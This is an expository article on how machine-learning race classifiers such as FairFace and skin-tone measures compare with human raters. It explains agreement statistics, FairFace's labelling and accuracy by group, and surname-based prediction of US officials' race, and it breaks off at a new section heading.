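# Labelling race and skin tone from photographs with machine learning, and how the labels compare with human raters

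## What is being labelled, and how agreement is measured

Social scientists often need the race or skin tone of people they know only from photographs, such as election candidates, officials or athletes, and they increasingly use software to label it. A race classifier is a program that takes an image of a face and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of racial categories. Other programs measure the colour of the skin and return a number. Researchers then use these labels in a count or a regression (the downstream analysis), where errors in the labels can change the results.

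A single photograph can receive four kinds of label. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, photographed 88 people of mixed racial heritage in the same grey T-shirt, against a white backdrop and under the same lights. The first label for each portrait is the race and ancestry the sitter reported. The second is the racial category that viewers choose, and in this study 499 paid online workers each categorised ten of the faces. Someone could also match the portrait to a numbered row of printed skin colours, and the number would be a third label. The fourth is the output of a machine-learning model given the photograph.

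The race people report for themselves can differ from the race raters assign to their photographs. In one set of photographs, everyone pictured had reported a mixed background, but crowd workers chose "biracial or multiracial" only about 10% of the time on average. They labelled the same faces Latino 26% of the time, Black 21%, Asian 21% and White 19%.

### Self-identified and ascribed race

Self-identified race is the category a person chooses for themselves, for example on a census form. Ascribed race is the category that other people assign to that person, or that a machine assigns after training on other people's judgements. *The multiple dimensions of race* (Roth, 2016) further distinguishes between a person's inner racial identity, the box they tick, the race observers see, the race the person thinks observers see, physical appearance and ancestry. One of Roth's examples, retold in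 IAPHS's *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, is a man called Salvador. He ticks White on the US census because no option fits him, and he believes Americans take him for Hispanic because of his accent and name.

A photograph does not show an accent or a name, so a stranger with only Salvador's picture might place him in yet another racial category. The US National Academies likewise list given names, dress, language and nationality among the things that feed into racial categorisation. Self-identified race is even harder to determine from a photograph, because it is a person's answer to a question. The answer may also change: Ma and colleagues cite research showing that multiracial people can identify differently at different times. A classifier can only guess the answer from appearance, though for some groups the guess will usually be right.

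*Shades of Race* (Feliciano, 2016) has some of the most useful evidence on how well people can guess self-identified race from photographs. Feliciano took about 4,700 profiles from the dating site Match.com, where people had ticked their own racial categories, and had at least seven undergraduates judge each person from the photographs alone. A category counted as the observed race if at least 60% of the students chose it. By that rule, the students saw 98% of self-identified Black daters as Black and 93% of self-identified White daters as White. Latinos were harder to classify, and on average only about 80% of the students looking at a self-identified Latino chose Latino. For people who ticked two categories, the students' judgments mostly did not match the self-identification. The students placed 74% of those who ticked Black and Latino in the Black category alone, and they classified those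 who ticked White and Latino as Latino (48%), ambiguous or other (30%) or White (22%).

Skin colour accounted for much of this. In Feliciano's model, the probability that observers would see a self-identified White dater as White was over 90% overall, but 63% for those with medium skin. The people whom observers "misclassify" are therefore not a random subset of their group, so a study that replaces self-identified race with observed race, or the reverse, will lose or gain people of a particular appearance.

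Whether to use ascribed or self-identified race depends on the research question. Someone studying how employers or police treat strangers has good reason to prefer ascribed race, since discrimination requires the employer or officer to have placed the person in a category. Someone counting how many legislators consider themselves Black needs self-identified race, and any label from a photograph is then a stand-in. Roth warns that the choice can significantly influence findings of racial inequality. It also affects how well a classifier appears to perform, because its accuracy is only its rate of agreement with a benchmark label, the label that the tester has decided to treat as correct. The same program can score well against one benchmark and badly against another.

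### What the machine does

Machine labelling is useful because many records that social scientists work with, such as lists of candidates, give a name and perhaps a photograph but no race. People can code race by hand, but this is slow. Feliciano's profiles got seven judgements each, more than 32,000 in total, which she divided among 29 students. A program can label the same pictures without tiring, and it gives the same answers every time it runs.

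A race classifier starts by finding the face and cropping the picture around it. The crop is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score for each category. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a program with three categories gives a face scores of 2.0 for Latino, 1.6 for White and 0.5 for Middle Eastern, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Most studies keep only the most probable category, so this face is recorded as "Latino", the same as a face whose probability of being Latino was 0.99.

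Developers train the network on many thousands of labelled faces rather than writing rules about hair or noses. An algorithm adjusts the network's calculations until it gives high probability to the supplied labels, so the network learns to reproduce the judgements of whoever supplied them. For FairFace, a race classifier with seven categories, the labels came from people looking at photographs, which is why *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) describes them as "observed race". A FairFace probability of 0.53 for Latino is a prediction about how such labellers would see the face, not the probability that the person would tick Latino on a form.

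Measuring pixel colour involves no racial categories. The program picks out the pixels that show skin, averages them and reports a value such as L*, the lightness axis of the CIELAB colour space, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The skin is only one of the things that determine this value, and lighting is another. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that under intense light a person at the darkest step of a 10-step scale may look like a 3.

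Skin tone can vary widely within a race and overlap between races, but researchers sometimes treat skin tone and race as the same thing. Barrett et al. (2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tone and found four that used racial words for the tones, including one with a category called "Asian-skin".

### Three skin-tone scales

Human raters usually record skin tone on a skin-tone scale, which is a set of colour swatches or described types. Three scales are very common, and their makers designed them for quite different purposes.

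The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the oldest of these scales in 1975 to choose safe doses of ultraviolet light for fair-skinned patients with psoriasis. He based the types on how people said their skin reacted to 45 to 60 minutes of midday summer sun in Boston. He began with four types and added type V (brown skin) and type VI (black skin) in 1986. In *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019) compared the six types with colour meter readings from the upper arms of 446 women. Measured lightness accounted for 60% of the variation in type across the whole sample but only about 5% among Black women, 71% of whom had put themselves in type VI. The scale can separate light skin from dark, but it distinguishes poorly among dark-skinned people. The technology industry nevertheless made it the standard for testing image software.

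PERLA, the Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America, made its palette for face-to-face surveys. According to PERLA's *The Color Palette*, the eleven tones came from internet photographs, and interviewers matched each respondent's face to one of them without showing the palette. Wells (2026) reports in *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS* that the team behind the US General Social Survey found two versions of the palette in circulation. They shared ten of their eleven colours, but the swatch numbered 3 on the official version was number 4 on the other. The team settled on the official eleven plus one lighter tone.

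The newest of the three is the Monk scale, ten shades that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022 for building and testing image software. Google's *A closer look at the research* explains that ten was a compromise, because raters could hardly use a 40-point scale reliably. In a survey of 2,214 people in the United States, Monk and Eyee (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, found that respondents considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than either the Monk scale or a 40-shade cosmetics palette, and saw no meaningful difference between the latter two. The survey is evidence about whether people feel represented, not about whether two raters will pick the same shade. Barrett et al. had 165 people rate images with either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale. The choice of scale made no significant difference to how uncertain the raters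 were or how much they disagreed, but the order of the swatches and the type of image did.

### Who the human raters are

There are at least three kinds of human rater. Trained coders work from written rules. In a 10-page protocol, Matias and colleagues forbade theirs to infer skin tone from a person's race or from the lighting. Crowd workers come from online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and usually get short instructions and a small fee; Ma and colleagues paid theirs $1.26 for about 20 minutes. Survey respondents rate photographs as part of a questionnaire. They have the least practice, but a researcher can average ratings from hundreds of them.

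Some raters fall between a crowd and a trained team. *Gone With the Bits* (2025), a study of image compression, used workers from the online platform Prolific, who first studied example images of all six Fitzpatrick types and then took a practice round with the correct answers shown. Feliciano's students had visual guides for skin colour, but for race she asked only for their best guess.

Many published comparisons of machine and human labels use crowd workers or survey respondents, so a program that "agrees with humans" often agrees with people who had no set rules for labelling. Untrained raters may be the better benchmark for a study of how strangers see one another, but the results can depend on who they are. Feliciano found that the share of photographs placed in each racial category shifted with the race and gender of the observers, and 84% of the crowd workers whom Barrett et al. recruited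 were White. Seven of the 50 papers that Barrett et al. reviewed did not make clear who had done the labelling.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of photographs to which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one category dominates. Suppose two raters label 100 photographs like this:

| | Rater B: White | Rater B: Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
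| Rater A: White | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: Black | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each of them says "White" 90% of the time, so if they had handed out their labels at random they would still have agreed on White in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and on Black in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

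κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the sample had contained equal numbers of each group, with 45 photographs that both raters called White, 45 that both called Black and the same 10 in dispute, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa is lower in the actual sample because the groups are so unequal. The lower value is appropriate for a study of Black politicians, where the photographs that matter are the 15 that at least one rater called Black, because both raters called only 5 of those Black.

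The same thing happens with real data. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether texts were relevant to various social distinctions. They agreed on 93.4% of the texts for skin tone and 93.6% for sexuality, but the kappas were 0.725 and 0.871. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 76% for skin tone and 50% for sexuality.

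Researchers often describe kappa values using a convention from Landis and Koch (1977), which calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 or above "almost perfect". The convention does not apply to percentages. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), which compares FairFace with human raters, introduces kappa scores and then reports "94.8% agreement", which it grades as almost perfect. Readers need to know whether this figure is kappa or raw agreement, because 94.8% raw agreement can go with a much lower kappa, as the table shows.

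Both statistics treat the two raters alike, but when one set of labels serves as the benchmark, error rates for each group are more informative. The false negative rate is the share of a group's members whom the classifier puts in another group, and the false positive rate is the share of people outside the group whom it puts in it. With Rater A as the benchmark and Rater B as the classifier, the false negative rate for Black is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and the false positive rate is 5 out of 90, or about 6%. Even a low false positive rate can cause a small group to be substantially overcounted. If 100 people in a sample of 1,000 are Black, a classifier with a 10% false negative rate and a 5% false positive rate will correctly label 90 of them as Black and mislabel 45 others as Black, for a total of 135.

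Skin-tone scores need other measures of agreement, because a disagreement between 4 and 5 is much smaller than one between 1 and 10. Correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether one rater's scores rise when the other's do. It ignores constant differences, so if one rater always answers two steps darker than the other, the correlation is 1 even though they never agree. *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys* (Gordon, Branigan and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends checking absolute agreement when a study compares average skin colour, and correlation when it relates skin colour to another variable.

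The choice of statistic can make the same labels look poor or excellent. When trained annotators in a study by Matias and colleagues used the Monk scale, their scores were identical only 38.8% of the time but within one step of each other 88% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can count near misses as small disagreements, was 0.935. Alpha was this high partly because the test sample had 100 people from each of the ten tones, and it is easier to rank people consistently when they are spread over the whole scale than when most of them are in the middle.

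If people disagree this much, it is fairer to test whether a machine agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another than to expect it to match any one of them perfectly. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a huge image collection, reports an average kappa for perceived race of 0.638 between humans and the classifier and 0.654 between humans. Overall agreement can be high even when agreement on one category is much lower. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), two members of the research team and Google's Gemini model sorted 300 AI-generated images by race. The two people reached a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini, both "substantial", but agreement among the three raters fell to 0.463 for the Hispanic category.

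## FairFace: how the dataset was labelled and how well its classifier works

FairFace is the name of both a dataset of 108,501 face photographs and the race classifier trained on it. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built the dataset after observing that the public face datasets of the time showed mostly White people. A classifier trained on few faces of other races could overcount or undercount people of those races. Most companies had by then stopped offering race classifiers, and FairFace was free.

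### Where the photographs and labels came from

Most of FairFace's photographs come from YFCC-100M, Yahoo's public collection of Flickr pictures, and the rest from Twitter, online newspapers and the web. Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted everyday pictures of ordinary people. Earlier datasets often relied on politicians and celebrities, who tend to be older or better-looking than average and whose pictures are usually taken by professional photographers. Others relied on web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return only stereotypical faces.

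To balance the racial groups, the FairFace team first had 7,125 randomly chosen faces labelled and used the labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped sampling there.

The seven categories are White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with the US census categories and split off the groups that, in their view, "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. The census treats Latino as an ethnicity, which a person of any race can have, but they treated it as a race because they thought observers can judge it from the face. The results below show that this was their least successful choice. They considered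 sorting faces by skin colour instead, but their measurements showed that skin colour could not separate East Asian from White faces.

Three crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each face. If at least two chose the same category, that became the label. If all three differed, three more workers labelled the face, and if those workers did not agree either, Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the picture. They then trained a model on the remaining labels, ran it over the whole dataset, and checked by hand every label that differed from the model's prediction.

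This procedure affects what the accuracy figures mean. A label chosen by two of the three workers counts the same as one chosen by all three. The faces that workers disagreed about most are missing from both the training and test photographs, but a researcher's own photographs will include such faces. The final check can catch workers' careless mistakes, but not labels that the workers and the model both got wrong.

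FairFace's labels record the race that crowd workers ascribed to each face, so its classifier learns to reproduce human judgements and cannot serve as an independent check on them. If a researcher suspects that her coders are labelling light-skinned Latinos as White, getting the same count from FairFace does not rule this out, because the crowd workers may have labelled such faces in the same way. The classifier also reproduces human judgements imperfectly. Khan and Fu (2021) point out in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that a classifier receives only the cropped face, whereas annotators may also take cues from clothing or the setting.

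### The network and its two sets of categories

A program called dlib first finds and crops the faces. The classifier is a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers. Its early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Each block of layers adds its result to its input, which makes a network this deep easier to train. Kärkkäinen and Joo used the same network design for every dataset they compared, so differences in the results come from the training photographs and labels.

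Users can download two versions of the race model. According to Kärkkäinen and Joo's instructions, one returns scores for all seven categories and the other for four: White, Black, Asian and Indian. The program also returns scores for two genders and nine age bands.

The four-category version has no category for Latino or Middle Eastern people. Because its probabilities must add up to 1 across its four categories, it still gives these faces one of the four labels, possibly with a high probability, and the output doesn't show that the appropriate category was missing. Researchers who use FairFace should therefore report which version they used.

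### Accuracy by group in 2019

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the seven-category classifier on three sets of photographs from outside the dataset: 8,000 faces from news outlets, 8,000 from a collection of protest pictures, and 5,000 from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela. Mechanical Turk workers labelled these faces too, and the table gives the percentage of each group's faces for which the classifier's label matched theirs.

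| Group | Twitter | News | Protests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89.9 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| Black | 69.5 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 81.5 |
| East Asian | 70.5 | 88.6 | 70.2 | 76.4 |
| Middle Eastern | 74.3 | 70.4 | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| Indian | 49.2 | 69.1 | 64.9 | 61.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 46.5 | 15.2 | 51.0 | 37.6 |
| Latino | 30.5 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 24.7 |
| All faces | 73.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 81.5 |

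The overall accuracy of 81.5% depends heavily on the results for White faces. Weighting all seven groups equally would lower it to 64%. The classifier mislabelled three in four Latino faces. It also did badly on Southeast Asian faces, but most of those errors must have been confusions with East Asian, because accuracy for the two groups combined was 88.3%. A researcher who needs only an "Asian" category can merge the two groups without losing much.

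FairFace has a reputation for balanced accuracy across races, which is well supported when it labels gender but, given these numbers, much less so when it labels race. Kärkkäinen and Joo write that its accuracy is consistent across race groups, but their main evidence is about gender. The FairFace model identified gender correctly for 96.2% of White faces and 95.1% of non-White faces. A model trained on LFWA+, a set of about 13,000 mostly White faces from newspapers, identified the gender of only 43% of Black women correctly, compared with 92% for the FairFace model.

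The figures are from 2019, but the classifier is still in use. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used it to label 56,000 AI-generated faces. They first tested it on the Chicago Face Database, which contains studio portraits of people who reported their own race. The classifier performed much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the rest when these were separate categories. They therefore merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern into "Others", which left four categories and gave about 90% accuracy. The merger makes the labels more reliable, but they no longer distinguish between the three groups.

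### Latino, Middle Eastern and White faces

An accuracy rate doesn't show which categories misclassified faces are put in. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Visual Representation and Stereotypes in News Media* (2022), in which Ash, Durante and colleagues trained their own classifier on FairFace's photographs and labels. They merged the two Asian categories, leaving six, and tested the classifier on 9,960 FairFace faces kept out of training. Each row below takes the faces that crowd workers placed in one category and shows the percentage that the classifier assigned to each category.

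| Workers' label | Latino | Middle Eastern | White | Indian | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | **49** | 10 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Middle Eastern | 16 | **52** | 22 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 12 | 8 | **75** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Indian | 13 | 7 | 2 | **67** | 6 | 5 |
| Black | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | **84** | 2 |
| Asian | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **91** |

Most of the FairFace classifier's errors involved White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. It labelled more than a fifth of the Middle Eastern faces as White. It misclassified Latino faces into every other category, a weakness that also matters for studies of Hispanic officials in US local government. It rarely misclassified Black or Asian faces.

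Despite this, the classifier predicted almost the same number of Latinos as the labels, 1,510 against 1,501. About half of the 1,510 were people the workers had labelled as another group, and they happened to offset the Latinos the classifier missed. The match depends on the mix of people in the test set, though Ash and colleagues find it reassuring. In a collection with many more White people and fewer Latinos, the 12% of White faces that the classifier mislabels as Latino would outnumber the Latinos it misses.

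Human raters make similar mistakes. Wei and colleagues had 19 people categorise faces, and they were right for 89% to 97% of White, Black and Asian faces but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that the classifier's errors arise because these categories are hard to infer from appearance alone, not because this particular classifier is defective. That seems right. Similar errors would also be expected if FairFace copies human judgements, because workers who cannot reliably tell two groups apart will label both inconsistently, and no network can learn a clear boundary from those labels.

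### Do different datasets teach the same categories?

If human judgements vary this much, the label "White" might cover somewhat different groups of people in different datasets. Khan and Fu tested this by comparing classifiers trained on different datasets. Each classifier should learn the unwritten rules for assigning race in its dataset, so if two classifiers label the same face differently, the rules may differ.

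Khan and Fu chose four datasets that researchers use to test image software for bias. They took 71,781 faces from FairFace, about 41,000 from RFW, about 20,000 from BFW and about 10,000 from LAOFIW. They used only the categories that all four datasets share, which are Black, White, Asian, and Indian or South Asian, so the experiment does not cover the Latino or Middle Eastern categories. They aligned every face in the same way and trained the same kind of network on 80% of each dataset, which gave them four classifiers. They then ran each classifier on all four datasets.

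Each classifier agreed fairly well with the labels of the other datasets, which suggests that the datasets share a core of labelling rules. Average agreement ranged from 72% for the BFW classifier to 81% for the FairFace classifier. The FairFace and LAOFIW classifiers each did slightly better on at least one other dataset than on their own held-out faces; FairFace's scored 86% on its own faces and 87% on RFW. The other two classifiers did best on their own faces, and BFW's had the largest drop, from 90% on its own faces to 64% on FairFace's.

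Such a drop may occur because the datasets apply conflicting rules, or because the test photographs show people unlike any in a classifier's training photographs. BFW, for example, has 20,000 pictures but only 800 different people. To find out which, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three separate parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. On RFW's faces, the three classifiers trained on thirds of FairFace reached a kappa of 0.83 with one another, while the four classifiers trained on the four full datasets reached 0.73. For every dataset except LAOFIW, the smallest, classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed more than those trained on different full datasets, even with two-thirds less training material. Khan and Fu infer that the datasets' rules conflict.

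This inference is plausible but not certain, because the three parts of the dataset share sources and gaps as well as labelling rules. If FairFace had few faces from some ethnic group, all three classifiers would have few examples of that group to learn from and might make the same guess about it.

Agreement also varied by category. The table shows the kappa among the four full classifiers, first averaged over the four datasets' faces and then for FairFace's faces alone.

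| Category | All four datasets | FairFace faces |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Asian | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| White | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Black was the most stable category and White the least. Khan and Fu also used the two datasets with many pictures per person to check whether the disagreements were random noise from bad photographs. For each person, they computed the share of all predictions that went to the most common category. Someone with 25 photographs gets 100 predictions from the four classifiers, so 90 "White" predictions give a score of 0.9. Some people had high scores and others had low ones, whereas random noise would have spread the disagreements evenly across people. This means certain individuals are consistently hard to place.

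Khan and Fu collected 27 to 49 web photographs for each of eight ethnic groups, two from each of four regions. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less on Filipinos (0.47) and Sardinians (0.49). Agreement was 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians, and only 0.35 for the Baloch, from western South Asia. Khan and Fu interpret these results as a sign that the datasets contain stereotypes. If so, the Black category looks stable because the datasets include a narrow range of Black people, perhaps mostly Americans of West African descent.

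Each group has so few photographs that the exact values mean little, but the difference between Korea and the Philippines is too large to dismiss. The suggestion about Americans also fits FairFace less well than the other datasets, because Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped sampling the United States partway through. Of the four datasets, FairFace had the lowest agreement on Black faces, as expected if its Black faces were more varied.

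### What balanced training photographs can fix

Kärkkäinen and Joo argue that biased models come mainly from biased datasets, so a balanced dataset can reduce the problem. Their best evidence is a comparison with UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 faces from two older collections and the web. UTKFace counts Middle Eastern people as White and has no Latino category. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on each dataset and tested both on the same photographs, which came from neither dataset. The FairFace classifier correctly labelled 82% of Black faces and 88% of Asian faces, compared with 70% and 51% for the UTKFace classifier. Because FairFace is five times larger, they repeated the test with a classifier trained on only 9,000 of its pictures. It still scored 76% and 83%, so the choice of photographs mattered as well as their number.

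Khan and Fu argue that equal numbers per category do not make a dataset diverse. A dataset can have as many Black faces as White ones and still leave out Ethiopians. It can also be perfectly balanced according to labels that other people would disagree about. They do not dispute that a mostly White dataset causes errors, but they argue that balancing the racial categories is not enough to fix them.

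Kärkkäinen and Joo report accuracy for models trained on 9,000 pictures, 18,000 pictures and the full dataset. For Middle Eastern faces, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% to 74%, so a lack of examples had been part of the problem. For Latino faces, it was 28%, 28% and 25%. A shortage of examples does not easily explain this lack of improvement. It makes more sense if observers have no consistent way of recognising Latinos by sight.

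Balanced training data does not guarantee equal accuracy, even where the correct answer is less open to dispute. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) found that gender classifiers trained on a set balanced by race and gender were still least accurate for Black women, though skewed training could widen the gap. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) studied face recognition, which matches pictures of the same person, and compared twelve ways of dividing 5,000 training images among four groups. The equal division produced the most uneven accuracy: 81% for Caucasian faces and 72% for African and Asian faces.

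*Reassessing demographic bias in face attribute classification* (Nemavhola, Viriri and Chibaya, 2026) reports race gaps of 0.11 to 0.13 on FairFace and 0.47 to 0.49 on UTKFace, which might suggest that balancing a dataset by race narrows the gap. The gap here is the difference in the accuracy of race prediction between the racial groups classified most and least accurately. In many other studies, "race gap" means a difference between races in how accurately a program recognises gender.

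Nemavhola and colleagues predicted the race labels in FairFace and UTKFace without training a race classifier on either dataset. They used three networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of objects and animals, to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then gave each face the race label of the other face in the same dataset with the most similar numbers. This got race right for 26% to 27% of FairFace's faces and 48% to 50% of UTKFace's.

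When a method is right only about a quarter of the time on average, there is less room for a large accuracy gap between groups. The FairFace classifier itself had a gap of 0.68 between White and Latino faces on the outside photographs of 2019. The method also favours large groups, because a face is more likely to have its closest match in a group with many pictures. If a dataset were 40% White and its smallest group 10%, picking matches at random would produce a gap of 0.30. Nemavhola and colleagues describe UTKFace's demographic mix as less controlled than FairFace's, so some of its larger gap may come from group sizes alone. Their numbers measure how general-purpose image features behave on the two datasets, so researchers should not treat them as error rates for FairFace's labels.

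### News photographs in the *New York Times* and on Fox News

Ash and colleagues built their classifier to study who appears in the news. They collected over two million web articles published by the *New York Times* and Fox News between 2000 and 2020, about 690,000 of which had a picture. One of the researchers writes in Bocconi University's *does media propagate stereotypes* that the classifier saved them from coding hundreds of thousands of images by hand, and that no human coder can guarantee the same consistency. However, a consistent classifier also repeats the same confusions across pictures.

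They used an existing program, FaceNet, to convert each face into 512 numbers, then trained a small network with three hidden layers to predict FairFace's race labels from those numbers, instead of using the FairFace classifier. The network's overall accuracy for race on the held-out FairFace faces was 73%.

Ash and colleagues checked the labels on the news pictures indirectly. They first compared the faces with the names in each article. The share of women in the pictures tracked the share of female words in the text fairly well, but the share of Hispanic faces had almost no relation to the share of Hispanic names (an R² of about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They attribute this to the names, which are a poor guide to who is pictured, though an inaccurate classifier would also weaken the relation. They then compared the faces with the countries each article mentioned, with better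 results. Hispanic faces were most strongly associated with Guatemala, Venezuela, Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, and Black faces with five African countries. Some Arab countries appeared further down the Hispanic list, which is consistent with the confusion shown in the table above.

The study found that White people and men were over-represented relative to the US population, Hispanics were under-represented, and Black and Asian people appeared roughly in proportion. Women made up less than a third of the faces in both outlets. Hispanics averaged 7% of the faces in the *Times* and 9% on Fox, but were about 19% of the US population in 2020.

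The result for women is much more reliable than the one for Hispanics, because the classifier was right about gender 91% of the time and made about as many errors in each direction. The result for Hispanics depends on the classifier's error rates on news photographs, which cannot be the same as those in the FairFace test. In that test, the classifier labelled 12% of White faces as Hispanic. White faces were 62% of those in the *Times*, so at the same rate they alone would have produced a Hispanic share of 7%, the entire share that Ash and colleagues found. The classifier probably makes fewer such errors on news photographs, partly because Ash and colleagues left out small background faces.

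The news study's classifier may still miss many Hispanic people. Kärkkäinen and Joo's own classifier recognised 95% of White faces in news photographs but only 27% of Latino ones. If the news study's classifier also recognised only 27%, it would measure a true Hispanic share of 19% as about 5%, plus any false positives. Hispanics may well be under-represented in these outlets, but classifier error could account for much of the measured shortfall. Hand-labelling a few thousand of the news faces would show how much of it is due to that error.

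Ash and colleagues also found that pictures with articles on crime showed more Black people than pictures with other articles in the same section and month. This difference was larger on Fox, while the difference for articles on poverty was larger in the *Times*. Pictures with articles on immigration showed more Hispanic people, especially on Fox. Pictures also tended to match occupational stereotypes, most strongly for Black people, even after the researchers accounted for each group's share of the workers in a job.

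Comparisons like these tolerate errors better than totals do. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a share *r* of Hispanic faces and wrongly labels a share *f* of all other faces as Hispanic. If the true Hispanic share differs between two sets of articles by *d*, the measured difference is

(*r* − *f*) × *d*

In the FairFace test, *r* was 0.49 and *f* was 0.09, so a true difference of ten percentage points would be measured as four. The errors shrink a real difference but do not create a false one, so the study's estimates would be too low.

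This holds only if the non-Hispanic people are similar in both sets of articles. The classifier labelled 16% of Middle Eastern faces as Hispanic but only 6% of Black faces, so a picture of Syrian refugees beside an article on immigration would tend to raise the measured Hispanic share. This problem affects the finding on crime less, because the classifier labelled few people of other groups as Black.

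## US local officials: race predicted from names and faces

FairFace's errors on Latino faces matter less when researchers also know people's names, because a surname such as Garcia is strong evidence that someone is Hispanic. Political scientists want to know how many US mayors and city councillors are Black, Hispanic or Asian, and whether cities with more Black residents elect more Black officials. Lee and Velez (2025), in *Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale*, combined names and faces to study these officials. They compared six ways of predicting race on more than 16,000 officials from over 800 cities, elected between 1950 and 2021.

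The benchmark labels came from non-profit organisations' lists, city council websites, news articles and the data used in earlier journal articles. Mechanical Turk workers, paid about 30 cents per official, supplied the race where these sources left gaps. In a check of 100 randomly chosen names, 4% of the workers' labels were wrong.

The benchmark therefore mixes self-identified race, which a council website may report, with ascribed race, such as a crowd worker's impression. Lee and Velez treat the labels mainly as ascribed race, which they think suits politicians because voters also go by impressions. Self-identified and ascribed race can differ. For example, Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, put White on her voter registration form in 2001 but publicly identifies as Asian or Indian American.

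### Predicting race from a surname and a place

The simplest of the six methods uses only the surname. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of every surname shared by at least 100 people, and the program returns those percentages as probabilities. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic in the 2020 census. Hispanic people also share relatively few surnames. The ten most common cover 14.2% of Hispanic people, compared with 4.4% for the ten most common among White people.

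Surnames are much less useful for identifying who is Black, because many Black and White Americans share them. According to census figures reproduced in NameCensus' *last names*, 71% of Smiths are White and 23% are Black, so the method labels every Smith White. It labels everyone named Williams Black, although only 48% are.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, adds the place where the person lives. It is popular partly because the vast majority of US states do not record race when people register to vote, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) explains. For each racial category, BISG computes

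(category's share of people with the surname × category's share of local residents) / category's share of the national population

and then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Black people are 23% of Smiths but 12% of the population, so they are about 1.9 times as common among Smiths as in the whole population. For White people the ratio is about 1.2. In a city that is 90% White and 5% Black, multiplying each ratio by the group's share of the city gives 1.2 × 0.90 = 1.08 for White and 1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095 for Black, so a Smith there is about 8% likely to be Black. In a city that is 30% White and 67% Black, a Smith is 78% likely to be Black.

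The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* that this may fail for Asian Americans, since people of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese descent have different surnames and often live in different places. They also found that about 10% of the population have surnames too rare for the census list, so BISG relies entirely on location for them.

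BISG is also a problem for studying politicians because it in effect treats an official as a randomly chosen resident of the city, when researchers want to find out whether officials resemble residents. Ferguson, Missouri, is 67% Black, but before 2014 it had never elected a Black mayor, and only two Black people had ever served on its council. BISG labels 36% of the candidates in its local elections as Black, when the true figure is 5%, so a researcher who relied on BISG would have missed much of the inequality.

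Lee and Velez tested two other methods that use names. Fully Bayesian BISG allows for errors in the census counts and adds first and middle names from the voter files of six Southern states that record race. The second method, a neural network called an LSTM, was trained on names labelled by race. It processes the full name letter by letter and does not use location.

### Faces found by searching for a name

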